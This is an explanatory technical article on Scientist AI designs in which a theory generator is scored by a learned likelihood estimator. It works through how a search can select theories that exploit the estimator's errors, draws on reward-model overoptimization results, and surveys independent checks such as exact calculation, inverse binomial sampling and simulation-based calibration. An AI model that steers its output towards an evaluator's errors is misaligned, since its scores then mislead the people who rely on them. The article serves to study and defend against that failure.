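# Held-out data and predictive checks against theories that fool a learned likelihood estimator

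## Theory generators and learned estimates of likelihood

Held-out data and predictive checks are statistical tools for testing a theory against observations that were not used to produce it. A theory here is any hypothesis, in words, mathematics or code, that implies probabilities for observations. Traditionally, people wrote the theories and could calculate exactly how well many of them fitted the data. In some proposed AI systems, a generator produces large numbers of theories and a neural network, the estimator, approximates how probable each theory makes the data. One such proposal is Scientist AI, from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the non-profit he launched in June 2025. The network's estimate can be wrong, and a theory that explains little can then outrank one that explains a great deal.

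### Two theories of a coin

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a theory once the data are in. It multiplies the prior, which is the theory's probability before the data, by the likelihood, which is the probability the theory gives to the data that actually occurred. Dividing by the sum of these products over all theories gives the posterior:

P(theory | data) = P(theory) × P(data | theory) / Σ P(theory′) × P(data | theory′)

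Suppose someone draws a coin from a bag in which 90% of the coins are fair and the other 10% land heads 80% of the time. They flip it ten times and get a particular sequence of eight heads and two tails.

| | Fair coin | Biased coin |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Likelihood | 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.00098 | 0.8⁸ × 0.2² ≈ 0.00671 |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.00088 | 0.00067 |
| Posterior | 0.57 | 0.43 |

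The flips are almost seven times as probable under the biased theory as under the fair one, but the fair theory still has a slightly higher posterior because its prior is larger. The posterior predictive distribution for the next flip is the average of the two theories' forecasts, weighted by their posteriors: 0.57 × 0.5 + 0.43 × 0.8 ≈ 0.63.

Likelihoods of long datasets are very small numbers, so statisticians work with their natural logarithms. The unit is the nat, and a difference of one nat is a factor of about 2.72 in likelihood. The log-likelihoods above are −6.93 for the fair coin and −5.00 for the biased one, a gap of 1.93 nats. Suppose a neural network estimates these values and puts the biased coin's log-likelihood 2 nats too high. The estimator error, meaning estimated minus true log-likelihood, is then +2. This error alone raises the posterior of the biased theory from 0.43 to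 0.85 and the forecast of heads from 0.63 to 0.75. A theory that owes its high score mainly to such an error is called an exploiting theory, though the term doesn't imply intent. Small errors add up. If the network overstates the log-likelihood of each flip by only 0.01 nats, then over 1,000 flips the theory gains 10 nats, a factor of about 22,000.

### The Scientist AI of 2025

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed running this calculation over theories of the world at large. In their design, a world model generates explanatory theories, written as logical statements in ordinary or formal language, which together form causal models. An inference machine then takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the probability of the answer. It is meant to match the posterior predictive distribution, the counterpart of the 0.63 above,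 but over a vast space of theories instead of two.

The prior in this design falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write a theory down, usually halving with each extra bit. A theory ten bits longer than its rival therefore starts about 1,000 times less probable (2¹⁰ = 1,024). To match its rival's posterior probability, it needs a log-likelihood 6.9 nats higher, but an estimator error of that size in its favor would have the same effect.

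Nobody can list every possible theory, so the world model samples them, and Bengio and colleagues look to GFlowNets to do this. A GFlowNet (generative flow network) is a neural network that builds an object step by step and is trained to produce each finished object with probability proportional to a reward. The partly built objects can be pictured as junctions in a system of pipes. A theorem from 2021, which *GFlowState* (2026) restates in a primer, guarantees that the probabilities are exactly proportional to the rewards once the flow into every junction equals the flow out.

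A perfectly trained GFlowNet with prior times likelihood as its reward would return the fair-coin theory in 57% of its samples and the biased-coin theory in 43%. It needs only the two products in the table, not the sum over all theories that makes the exact posterior infeasible to compute when there are many theories. Sampling in proportion to the reward also retains competing explanations. If two theories fit the data equally well and only one implies that an action is harmful, Bengio and colleagues want the system to report a substantial probability of harm, whereas a system that kept only the single best theory might report none.

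Researchers have used the method on a small scale. For instance, *Bayesian learning of Causal Structure and Mechanisms with GFlowNets and Variational Bayes* (2022) applied it to theories about which variables cause which. Bengio and colleagues concede that such work has covered only specialised theories with short descriptions, and that no one has yet shown how the approach scales.

### Where the learned likelihood enters

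A theory of a coin gives the probability of heads directly, but most theories leave much unstated. To find how probable a theory of weather and gardens makes wet grass, we have to sum over every combination of unobserved circumstances, such as rain, snow, sleet, and whether someone turned on the sprinkler. This is called marginalization, and the number of terms in the sum grows exponentially with the number of unobserved facts. A hundred unobserved yes-or-no facts have about 10³⁰ joint settings. Some theories have a structure that permits shortcuts, but large ones in general do not.

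For this reason, Bengio and colleagues allow the inference machine itself to estimate the likelihood of the data under each theory. The reward that trains the generator is then partly the output of another neural network, the same one that answers questions.

The passage considers only estimation errors that count against a theory. Detailed theories that take a lot of computation tend to put nearly all their probability on a few configurations of the data. An inference machine short of computing power will often fail to find those configurations, and so will rate the likelihood too low. The passage treats this as tolerable and even natural. Chemistry beats quantum physics for large molecules, for example, because it gives usable predictions with a feasible amount of computation. Errors in a theory's favour are more serious, because an overrated theory shapes the system's answers, while an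 underrated one just goes unused. A generator optimised for high scores is also pushed towards theories that the estimator overrates.

The design also contains a loop, in which theories sampled from the world model produce synthetic data that help train the inference machine, which may in turn score the world model's theories. Bengio and colleagues see a large advantage in synthetic data because the network's accuracy is then limited by computing power rather than the supply of real data. With unlimited computing power, their training objective has a single correct solution. When computing power is limited, they propose putting confidence intervals around the network's outputs. But synthetic data can teach the network only what the sampled theories imply, so real observations are needed to check whether those theories match the world.

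### The designs of 2026

In 2026 LawZero redescribed the system in *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues. They divide it into a generator, which proposes hypotheses and arguments, and an estimator, which only assigns probabilities. The estimator must be neutral, so its training gives it no signal about the effects of its own answers, a property they call consequence invariance. The generator, however, is allowed to produce misleading or even self-serving arguments, because nothing it proposes counts until the estimator approves it.

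The precedent for pairing a theory generator with a learned likelihood estimator is the theory of proof systems, in which a weak but trustworthy verifier can make good use of advice from a powerful prover it does not trust. The analogy is only partial, because mathematicians can bound the chance that the verifier in a proof system accepts a false claim, and a trained neural network comes with no such bound. Even if the network is neutral between theories, its estimate of a log-likelihood can still be wrong by 2 nats.

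Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account so far in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, in a version dated 14 July 2026. The central component is now the Predictor, which takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the Predictor might return 0.05. An Explainer proposes latent statements, which are unobserved claims that would help to explain the subject of the query. For a mathematical conjecture, a latent statement might be a sketch of a proof. The Explainer only proposes these statements, and the Predictor assigns their probabilities. The system can average over several sampled sets of them to improve on the Predictor's immediate answer.

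A process called contextualization also changes the training data by recording most text as an event. The dataset labels "the Flat Earth Society stated X" as true but leaves open whether X is true. The Explainer must then include the truth of X among its latent statements whenever it explains why someone asserted X.

The generator now proposes statements relevant to one query, whereas the 2025 world model sampled theories of the data. If anything, the method now depends more on a learned probability, because the Predictor estimates both how plausible a latent statement is and what follows from it.

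All of these are designs. Bengio and colleagues specify the requirements for contextualization but say they offer no completed algorithm for it. They also require the training objective to reach its minimum only at the exact Bayesian posterior, without supplying a tested procedure that achieves this. They explicitly assume that the trained Predictor comes close to the posterior on the queries it will meet, and add that after any finite amount of training there may be rare queries on which it is overconfident. In their formal statement, "rare" means rare among the queries put to the deployed system, and statements that a search has selected for their high scores need not resemble those queries. Fornasiere and colleagues also describe the work as under way, with much still to do, and the September 2026 funding is to pay for its next phase, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives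 $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

### Neural likelihood estimation as scientists already practise it

Learned likelihoods themselves are nothing new. In particle physics, cosmology, ecology and neuroscience, many theories take the form of a simulator: a program that accepts parameters, draws random numbers and outputs artificial data. Running it is easy. Calculating the probability that it would produce one given dataset is usually infeasible, for the reason that applied to the wet grass. The field that deals with this problem is simulation-based inference, and Papamakarios, Sterratt and Murray (2018), in *Sequential Neural Likelihood*, set out one of its methods:

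1. Draw many parameter settings θ, at first from the prior.
2. Run the simulator once at each setting and store the pair of θ and the simulated data x.
3. Train a neural network q(x | θ), a conditional density, to give high probability to each simulated x under the θ that produced it.
4. Insert the real observations x₀ and treat q(x₀ | θ) as the likelihood in Bayes' rule.
5. Draw new settings from the resulting approximate posterior, simulate again, retrain on all pairs so far, and repeat.

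Step 3 works because of an identity. Averaged over the simulated pairs,

E[log q(x | θ)] = −E[KL(p(x | θ) ‖ q(x | θ))] + constant,

where p is the true likelihood and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average number of nats by which log p exceeds log q on data simulated from the theory. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree. Raising the left-hand side therefore pushes q towards p at every θ from which simulations come. Papamakarios and colleagues point out that with a moderate number of simulations the network is most accurate where the simulations are dense. The later rounds exploit this by concentrating effort on settings that look probable given x₀, and the authors report that this cuts the number of simulations by orders of magnitude.

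By the same identity, the estimator's average error on data simulated from a theory is minus the divergence, so it cannot be positive. Large positive errors, which favour the theory, need data that the theory seldom or never produces, and real observations are such data when the theory is wrong. Suppose a theory says that a coin lands heads 1% of the time. The true probability of eight heads in ten flips is then about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵, and a million simulated runs would almost certainly contain no example, so the network has to extrapolate. An estimate of one in a million would look suitably small but would be about 19 nats too high. The error is harmless here because the fair-coin theory gives the same result a much higher probability, 0.04. With large datasets and many rival theories, such an error is not guaranteed to be harmless.

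Repeated rounds offer some protection. If the network overestimates the likelihood of x₀ at some setting, the procedure runs more simulations there, and as the network learns where those simulated data fall, it assigns less probability to x₀. Repeated rounds correct underestimates less reliably, because the procedure seldom runs more simulations at those settings.

How much of this carries over to a Scientist AI is an open question. Papamakarios and colleagues recommend their sampling scheme as a default for problems with tens of parameters, if the parameters are not extremely correlated, and mention other schemes for larger problems. In every case the parameters belong to one fixed simulator. A generator that writes theories in English or in code has a far larger space of possible theories, and a theory in English can't be simulated until a person or another network turns it into a simulator.

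### Training, validation and test data

Developers usually guard against a model that only appears to fit by dividing the data into three sets. They fit the model's internal parameters to the training data, then use separate validation data to choose between fitted models or decide when to stop training. Only after making all these choices do they use the test data, to measure the chosen model's performance. Validation scores tend to overstate that performance slightly, because the developer chose the model for its good validation score.

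A system with a generator and an estimator needs two such divisions, and they can involve different kinds of data.

| | Estimator | Generator |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Simulated pairs of theory and data that set the network's weights | Real records whose estimated likelihood forms the reward |
| Validation | Further pairs, for choosing the network's size and stopping point | Further records, for choosing among finished theories |
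| Test | Pairs scored once, at the end | Records scored once, at the end |

Held-out data are existing records that the developer keeps from the generator, the estimator or both. This choice matters because a record new to the generator may have been in the estimator's training set. The two test rows also measure different things. A good result on the estimator's test pairs is an average over the theories that supplied those pairs, so it does not limit the error for the theory that a search ranks first.

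## Why held-out data alone do not expose a fooled estimator

A developer who doubts a high-scoring theory will usually test it on records that the generator was not given. If the score drops sharply, the theory had fitted accidents of the old records, but a theory whose score holds up may still exploit the estimator, because the same network produced both scores.

### Overfitting and estimator error

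Let D be the records on which the generator trained, and let W be the theory's predictive worth, meaning the average log score it would truly earn on new records of the same kind. Counting everything in nats per record,

estimated score on D − W = (true score on D − W) + (estimated score on D − true score on D)

The first bracket is ordinary overfitting, which can happen without a neural network, and the second is estimator error. For example, a theory that ten coin flips must come out in exactly the order just observed gives those flips a probability of 1 but is useless for predicting the eleventh. Held-out records remove the overfitting part of the gap, because a theory built without them has a true score on them that averages W. The estimator error remains whenever the network makes the same mistake about the new records as about the old.

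Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and a theory consists of a long text from which a careful reader could work out a 30% chance of heads. The network misses this and returns 70%, a frequency it learned from earlier flips. The theory's estimated score on held-out flips then averages −0.61 nats per flip, although its true score is −0.95. A rival theory that the coin is fair scores −0.69, which the network estimates correctly. After 100 held-out flips, the first theory leads by about 8 nats when it should trail by about 26. The false lead grows with more flips, reaching about 82 nats after 1,000.

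The forecasts in this example come entirely from the network, so the held-out flips test the network and not the theory. If the estimated probabilities of all possible outcomes sum to 1 under every theory, no theory can, on average, get a better estimated score than the process that produces the data. But when a network returns one probability per query, those probabilities need not sum to 1, so this limit may not hold. Bengio and colleagues expect that in practice their Predictor will never exactly represent a consistent probability distribution.

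A check can therefore vary the records, the scorer, or both. An independent scorer is any method that does not rely on the estimator used to select the theory, such as exact calculation on a small enough case.

| | Same estimator | Independent scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Records the generator has seen | Detects neither fault, and merely repeats the score that won the search | Detects estimator error on those records, but not overfitting |
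| Records the generator has not seen | Detects overfitting, but not estimator error that recurs on new records | Detects both faults, without showing which one is to blame |

When an independent scorer gives a theory a bad score on unseen records, a developer can find the cause by running the same scorer on the old records. If the theory does well on the old records, it has overfitted. If it does badly on both sets but the estimator rates it highly, the estimator's rating is wrong.

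### The best of 10,000 equally good theories

An estimator can be right on average and still badly overrate the theory it ranks first. Suppose 10,000 theories have the same prior and the same true likelihood, and the estimator's errors in log-likelihood are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 3 nats. The largest of 10,000 standard normal draws is about 3.85 on average, so the top-ranked theory has an expected error of 3 × 3.85 ≈ 11.6 nats, which multiplies its apparent likelihood by more than 100,000. If another theory were truly 8 nats better than all of these, and the estimator scored it without error, it would typically rank behind about 38 of them. With a million theories, the top-ranked theory's expected error rises to 14.6 nats.

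Sampling in proportion to the reward, as a GFlowNet does, reduces the effect but does not remove it. The reward contains the exponential of the estimated log-likelihood, so a theory whose log-likelihood is overestimated by k nats is drawn e^k times as often as its true likelihood warrants.

 An error of 3 nats, for example, makes a theory about 20 times as likely to come up. Multiplying the bell curve of errors by this factor gives another bell curve:

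exp(−x²/18) × exp(x) ∝ exp(−(x − 9)²/18)

The spread is unchanged, but the mean has moved from zero to 9 nats, which is the variance of the errors. That figure is for a very large pool, and the shift is slightly smaller with 10,000 theories. The shift grows with the square of the standard deviation. At a standard deviation of 6 nats the formula gives 36, but the largest error among 10,000 theories would be only about 23. Most of the sampler's draws would then be from a handful of the most overrated theories, much as if it had picked the top scorer.

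Whether held-out records help depends on how strongly the estimator's errors on them correlate with its errors on the records used to pick the winner. If the two sets are of equal size and the errors have correlation ρ, the winner's expected error on the held-out set is ρ × 11.6 nats. When the errors are specific to particular records, the correlation is near zero and the inflation disappears. But if the network gets the theory itself wrong, the error recurs on every record and the correlation is high. At a correlation of 0.9, 10.4 of the 11.6 nats remain.

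Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a general limit for this kind of selection. They study the reward earned by a chosen response, but their argument assumes only that the selected quantity is normally distributed and that the starting rule chooses independently of it, so the limit also applies to estimator errors. If K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between informed selection and this blind starting rule, the average of the selected quantity can rise by at most σ√(2K), where σ is its standard deviation. Taking the best of 10,000 has a divergence of 8.2 nats, so the limit is 12.2 nats, just above the actual rise of 11.6. Sampling by exponentiated score has a divergence of 4.5 nats and reaches its limit of 9 nats exactly. A developer can reduce the inflation by searching less hard or by making the estimator's errors smaller,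 but scoring held-out records with the same estimator does neither.

### LawZero's case for an untrusted generator

Fornasiere and colleagues see a practical advantage in having the estimator evaluate an untrusted generator, because designers can concentrate on making the estimator neutral and let the generator be inventive. Bengio and colleagues add that the training objective penalizes the Predictor for giving contradictory probabilities to the Explainer's statements. An explanation that looks plausible at every step but does not support its conclusion should therefore contain an inconsistency that training penalizes. They also expect a misread statement to fit some records by luck but conflict with the paraphrases, translations and measurements that bear on the same fact.

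The 2025 design has a further safeguard: a network short of computing power tends to underestimate the likelihoods of theories that take a lot of computation to infer from. In the 10,000-theory example, if the errors average −5 nats instead of zero, the top scorer is still overrated by about 6.6 nats. The average underestimate would have to reach 11.6 nats before the winner's expected inflation disappeared. The safeguard also covers only theories that require a lot of computation. When a network cannot interpret a theory's text and falls back on familiar frequencies, as in the coin example, this failure can raise the theory's score.

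Even neutral errors can lead the search to a badly overrated theory, as in the 10,000-theory example, where the errors are independent and average zero.

Bengio and colleagues' argument for the Predictor's accuracy relies on the assumption that training brings it close to the exact posterior on deployment queries. Formally, they assume that the share of these queries on which the two differ by more than a tolerance goes to zero, and so does the tolerance. From this they prove that overconfidence becomes rare. For instance, the Predictor will seldom return more than 95% where the exact posterior is below 90%.

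Suppose the Predictor is still overconfident on one deployment query in a million. Ordinary users would seldom enter such a query. A generator that drew 100 million candidate statements from the same distribution would produce about 100 of them, and if it kept the highest-rated candidates, it would tend to keep these. Training a generator on the Predictor's scores would shift it away from that distribution, towards whatever the Predictor rates highly.

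The assumption could be read as concerning whatever queries the running system selects, including those that arise from the Explainer's proposals. It would then cover the search, but only by taking for granted what is in dispute, that the Predictor is accurate wherever a search for high scores ends up. The assumption also holds the distribution of queries fixed during training, whereas that distribution would shift each time the generator learned something. Bengio and colleagues place adversarial queries outside the scope of their paper.

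The assumption also bounds the difference between two probabilities rather than their ratio, which suits yes-or-no questions better than likelihoods. If a theory gives a dataset a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ and the network returns 10⁻⁴, the difference is less than 0.0001, but the estimator error is 13.8 nats. A system could avoid such tiny numbers by estimating one record at a time and adding the logarithms, but then small errors can accumulate, as they did over the 1,000 coin flips.

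None of this refutes LawZero's main safety theorem, which concerns dangerous Predictors that would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many queries. The theorem does not cover harm from uncoordinated mistakes, but selection can turn such mistakes into a consistent bias. The 10,000 errors are independent, yet nearly all the ones that the search selects favor the theory. Experiments still need to test whether a generator trained on the Predictor's scores would produce the same kind of bias, and the closest experiments so far concern reward models.

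### What happened to reward models

A reward model is a neural network trained to predict which of two responses a person will prefer. Developers use its score as a target when they train language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when this optimization goes too far. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judges. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. They held out 10% of these pairs and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model's responses against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

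One of their methods, best-of-n sampling, generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other was reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. Under both methods the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score went on climbing. With d for the square root of the divergence from the original language model, the gold scores followed

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

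reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level by α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats of divergence, and then tested it successfully at n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

Loss on Gao and colleagues' held-out pairs did little to predict the fall. Those pairs were ordinary sampled responses, like the training pairs, so the loss measured a proxy's accuracy before anyone had searched for high scores. The researchers suspected that two proxies with equal held-out loss would hold up equally well under optimization, but found only weak evidence for this. They needed the gold model, an independent scorer, to see where the real improvement stopped.

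Independent normal noise, as in the 10,000-theory example, cannot explain why the gold score fell. If the proxy score is the gold score plus such noise, and the gold scores are themselves normally distributed, then the real share of any apparent lead is

variance of gold scores ÷ (variance of gold scores + variance of noise)

If the theories' true log-likelihoods have a standard deviation of 4 nats and the estimator's errors have a standard deviation of 3 nats, 16/25 of a theory's apparent advantage is real. A theory that appears to be 20 nats better than average is then about 13 nats better, and a harder search still brings some improvement. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data, where the proxy's score no longer tracked the gold score. A theory generator could similarly produce a theory unlike any in the network's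 training data. Held-out records are a poor defense against this because they can closely resemble the training data even when the theory does not.

Larger proxies and more training data both reduced the damage. The gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for a language model with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, so the stronger generator did not exploit the proxy more. But Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes, and they caution that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy actively.

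*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the finding to methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula from 2022 fitted these methods too, with GPT-4's comparisons of responses as the measure of quality.

Aouad and colleagues updated the experiment in September 2026, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied the number of training comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and tested the proxies on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n selection reached at any n. This peak grew roughly as √(log M), which explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the preference labels contained no noise. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well.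 Under either formula, adding data improved protection slowly. If the square-root form held exactly, doubling the peak would require raising M to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion.

They also replaced best-of-n with a rule that weights each response by its original probability times exp(β × proxy score), where β now sets the strength of the selection. If we replace the original probability with the prior and the proxy score with the estimated log-likelihood, and set β to 1, this becomes Bayes' rule with an estimated likelihood, which gives the distribution a GFlowNet is meant to sample from. The peak gold score grew with the data as before, so the system still depended on the proxy's accuracy when sampling replaced maximization.

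Reward models differ from likelihood estimators in ways that could matter. A reward model learns from comparisons of responses, whereas a likelihood estimator can learn from simulations of the theories themselves, and a developer can run more simulations of the kinds of theories the search is moving toward. But errors in log-likelihood can add up over thousands of records, while a reward model scores each response once. Both the 2022 and the 2026 experiments also had a gold model that could easily score every response and was correct by definition. A developer checking a theory of the real world has no such model and must find another scorer that does not share the estimator's mistakes.

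## Testing a theory without the estimator that selected it

The most direct replacement for the estimator is the calculation it approximates. That calculation is usually infeasible for a whole theory and dataset, but a developer can often do it for a small part of both.

### Exact calculation on a small case

Suppose a theory of weather and gardens leaves 100 yes-or-no facts unstated, and only 20 of them affect whether one particular lawn is wet. Those 20 facts have about a million joint settings. A computer can calculate the exact probability of wet grass by multiplying the probability of each setting by the probability of wet grass under it, then adding up the products. This requires a theory with explicit probabilities and some records about that lawn. The estimator then scores the same records under the same theory, and any difference is estimator error.

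With 50 such facts, the sum would already have about 10¹⁵ terms. The method can also miss the fault, because a network may handle small cases well and large ones badly. If a theory scores high because of how the network handles all 100 facts together, a fragment with 20 may show no error. A large error on a small case is a good reason to distrust the estimator's score, but a small error is only weak evidence that the full theory's score is accurate.

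### Counting matches in simulations

If the theory is a program that produces artificial data, a developer can run it many times and count how often the output matches a real record. The fraction of matches is right on average. Its logarithm is too low on average, because the logarithm falls more steeply below the true value than it rises above it. When the noise is small,

average of log p̂ ≈ log p − ½ × (relative standard deviation of p̂)²

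where p is the true probability and p̂ the estimate. A relative standard deviation of 20% costs a theory 0.02 nats per record, or 20 nats over 1,000 records. A comparison of two equally good theories then favors the one with the less noisy estimate.

Raw counts have a worse problem, as van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma (2020) explain in *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling*. There is always some chance of no matches, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the average log-likelihood estimate is minus infinity too. Adding one to both the number of matches and the number of runs fixes this, but makes the estimate too high for rare records. With 100 runs and a record whose true probability is 1 in 1,000, it is about 2.4 nats too high on average. Researchers often treat a difference of 5 to 10 nats as strong evidence, so a few records that a theory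 can barely explain could reverse a comparison in its favor.

Van Opheusden and colleagues recommend inverse binomial sampling instead. The developer runs the program until its output first matches the record. If that happens on run K, the estimated log-likelihood is

−(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(K − 1))

or zero if the first run matches. This estimate has no bias at any probability, and its standard deviation never exceeds 1.28 nats per record. The average number of runs is 1/p, so the method spends most of its effort on the records that the theory finds hardest to produce. In three model-fitting problems from cognitive science, van Opheusden and colleagues found that it generally recovered parameters more accurately than a fixed number of runs at the same average cost.

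Inverse binomial sampling could expose the 19-nat error in the earlier example, where a theory says that a coin lands heads 1% of the time and a network overestimates the probability of eight heads in ten flips. The method can take the flips one at a time, which requires about 800 simulated flips on average. Once adjusted for the 45 possible orders, its estimates center on the correct log probability of −33 nats with a standard deviation of about 3.6, so the network's estimate of −13.8 would clearly be too high.

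The method needs records with discrete values and a program that can simulate each record given the earlier ones. If the theory cannot produce a record, the sampling never ends, so the developer has to limit the number of runs. A developer who uses the method to choose among many theories should rescore the winner with new simulations. Van Opheusden and colleagues give this advice for fitted parameters, because the best of many noisy scores is too high on average.

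### Forecasts with stated probabilities

Some theories state a probability for each event outright. A developer can record these forecasts, wait for the outcomes or look them up, and score the forecasts without simulating anything. The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The Brier score for a yes-or-no event is (q − y)², where q is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. If the event's true probability is p, the average Brier score is

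p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

which is lowest when q equals p. The log score is also best on average when q equals p. Statisticians call such scoring rules proper, since a forecaster can't expect to gain by stating anything other than the true probability. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, a forecast of 30% has an average Brier score of 0.37, an even forecast has 0.25, and the correct forecast has 0.21.

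The Brier and log scores differ most over rare events. Suppose one theory gives an event a probability of 1%, another gives it one in a million, and the event happens. Their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.98 and 1.00, but their log scores differ by 9.2 nats. If each forecast uses all earlier records, the log scores add up to the theory's log-likelihood, so the log score is the one that fits Bayes' rule. The Brier score is useful when the developer doesn't want one badly recorded outcome to decide the comparison.

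Scoring takes almost no computation. Deriving probabilities from the theory itself is harder, but if the estimator supplies them, the test is no longer independent. The log score also fails if the probabilities for all outcomes do not sum to one. Someone who gives 90% to rain and 90% to no rain scores −0.11 nats whatever the weather, which is better than the −0.69 nats for a forecast of 50% each.

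### Checking that the estimates sum to one

The same requirement gives the developer a way to audit the estimator at the selected theory. Under any theory, the probabilities of all possible datasets sum to one. Take a theory with only three possible outcomes, of which C is the one that actually occurred:

| Outcome | True probability under the theory | Inflated estimate | Normalized but wrong estimate |
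|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| C (observed) | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Sum | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The inflated estimate gives the theory an extra 1.79 nats, but the estimates for all possible datasets then sum to 1.5 instead of 1, which exposes the error. When there are too many possible datasets to list, importance sampling can estimate the sum. The developer draws artificial datasets from a distribution with known probabilities, divides the estimator's value for each by its probability under that distribution, and averages the results. Drawing A, B and C with probability 1/3 each gives values of 2.1, 0.6 and 1.8, which average 1.5. The test needs no real data, so a developer can repeat it for every theory the search favors without using up held-out records.

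Some networks instead estimate the ratio of the data's probability under one theory to its average probability under all theories. *Likelihood-free MCMC with Amortized Approximate Ratio Estimators* (2019) describes a version of the test for these networks. The developer simulates data from many theories drawn from the prior and weights each dataset by the estimated ratio for the selected theory. If the ratios are right, the weighted datasets look like simulations from that theory, and a second network trained to tell the two apart should fail. It might also fail because it is a poor classifier, so the developer should check that it can at least distinguish the selected theory's simulations from the unweighted datasets.

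A theory can fail this test without being overrated. *Contrastive Neural Ratio Estimation for Simulation-based Inference* (Miller, Weniger and Forré, 2022) examined a type of ratio estimator that failed the test even though its posteriors were accurate. Its training allows an arbitrary error that depends on the dataset and not on the theory. This error multiplies every theory's likelihood by the same factor, so it cancels out in Bayes' rule. Miller and colleagues changed the training objective to discourage the error, and the new estimator passed.

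The test can also miss a serious error. In the example of the 1% coin, the network's 19-nat overestimate adds only one millionth to the sum. Widespread overestimates change the sum noticeably. If a network overstated the log-likelihood of every possible flip by 0.01 nats, the estimated probabilities of all sequences of 1,000 flips would sum to about 22,000 instead of 1. Checking one flip at a time is easier, and the estimated probabilities of heads and tails would sum to 1.01.

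A normalized density model, such as the network that Papamakarios and colleagues train, passes for every theory because its total is one by construction. The last column of the table shows that passing is not enough, since the network has moved probability from A and B onto the observed outcome, C, and the theory still gains 1.79 nats. Simulations from the theory would expose the mistake, because 100 runs would produce C about 10 times, not 60. But if the theory almost never produces an outcome, even a very large number of runs may not include it.

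### Simulation-based calibration

Instead of auditing one theory, a developer can test the inference procedure on many simulated cases with known answers. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018) set out the standard method in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*:

1. Draw a parameter setting from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset with that setting.
3. Run the inference procedure on the dataset and draw, say, 99 settings from the posterior it returns.
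4. Count how many of the 99 are lower than the true setting.
5. Repeat many times and plot the counts.

If the inference is exact, the true setting and the 99 draws come from the same distribution, so every count from 0 to 99 is equally likely and the plot is flat. Peaks at both ends mean the posteriors are too narrow, or overconfident. A hump in the middle means they are too wide, and a slope means they are biased in one direction.

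A flat plot shows that the computation is correct on average over the prior. Talts and colleagues stress that it does not guarantee correctness for any single observation, or that the model is rich enough to capture the truth. They recommend posterior predictive checks to test whether the model is rich enough. The averaging is a serious limitation for a theory found by search, because an estimator that was badly wrong on one theory in a million would almost certainly pass a calibration test with 10,000 simulated cases.

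*Posterior SBC*, by Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), narrows the test to the neighborhood of the observed data by drawing the settings from the posterior instead of the prior. This is closer to what an auditor of a selected theory needs. But if the only available posterior comes from the faulty estimator, the settings reflect its mistakes and may never include a theory it wrongly ruled out.

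In *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) tested calibration by measuring coverage, which is how often a region that should contain the true parameters with, say, 95% probability actually does. They used seven benchmarks, from a toy problem to gravitational waves, and training budgets from 1,024 to 131,072 simulations. Every method they tried was overconfident on at least one benchmark, including the sequential neural likelihood method of Papamakarios and colleagues. Overconfidence tended to be worse with small budgets, and large budgets did not always prevent it.

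Testing the sequential methods took a lot of computation because each simulated dataset required a full new round of simulation and training. Hermans and colleagues repeated this for 300 datasets at every simulation budget, which took about 2,800 days of processor time on average, compared with 200 for methods that train one network for all datasets. Checking sequential neural likelihood would have taken too much computation on four of the seven benchmarks. All the problems had at most three parameters of interest, and the researchers expected similar or worse results with more parameters.

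Good coverage alone doesn't prove that an estimator is useful. Hermans and colleagues point out that a procedure has perfect coverage if it ignores the data and returns the prior. Such a procedure also produces a flat calibration plot for the parameters. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) shows that what simulation-based calibration can detect depends on which quantities the developer ranks. Where the likelihood can be calculated, ranking parameter settings by the likelihood they give the simulated data would catch this procedure, because the true setting would come near the top too often.

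Recent results on overconfidence are mixed. In *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training*, Laplante, Hikida and colleagues (2026) still describe it as common when simulations are scarce. They improved coverage on their benchmarks by training the network against a worst-case version of its data. *Simulation-Based Inference for Cluster Cosmology with Set-Based Neural Network Architectures* (2026) reports a network that passed both simulation-based calibration and a joint test of all parameters, with an almost unnoticeable trend towards overconfidence.

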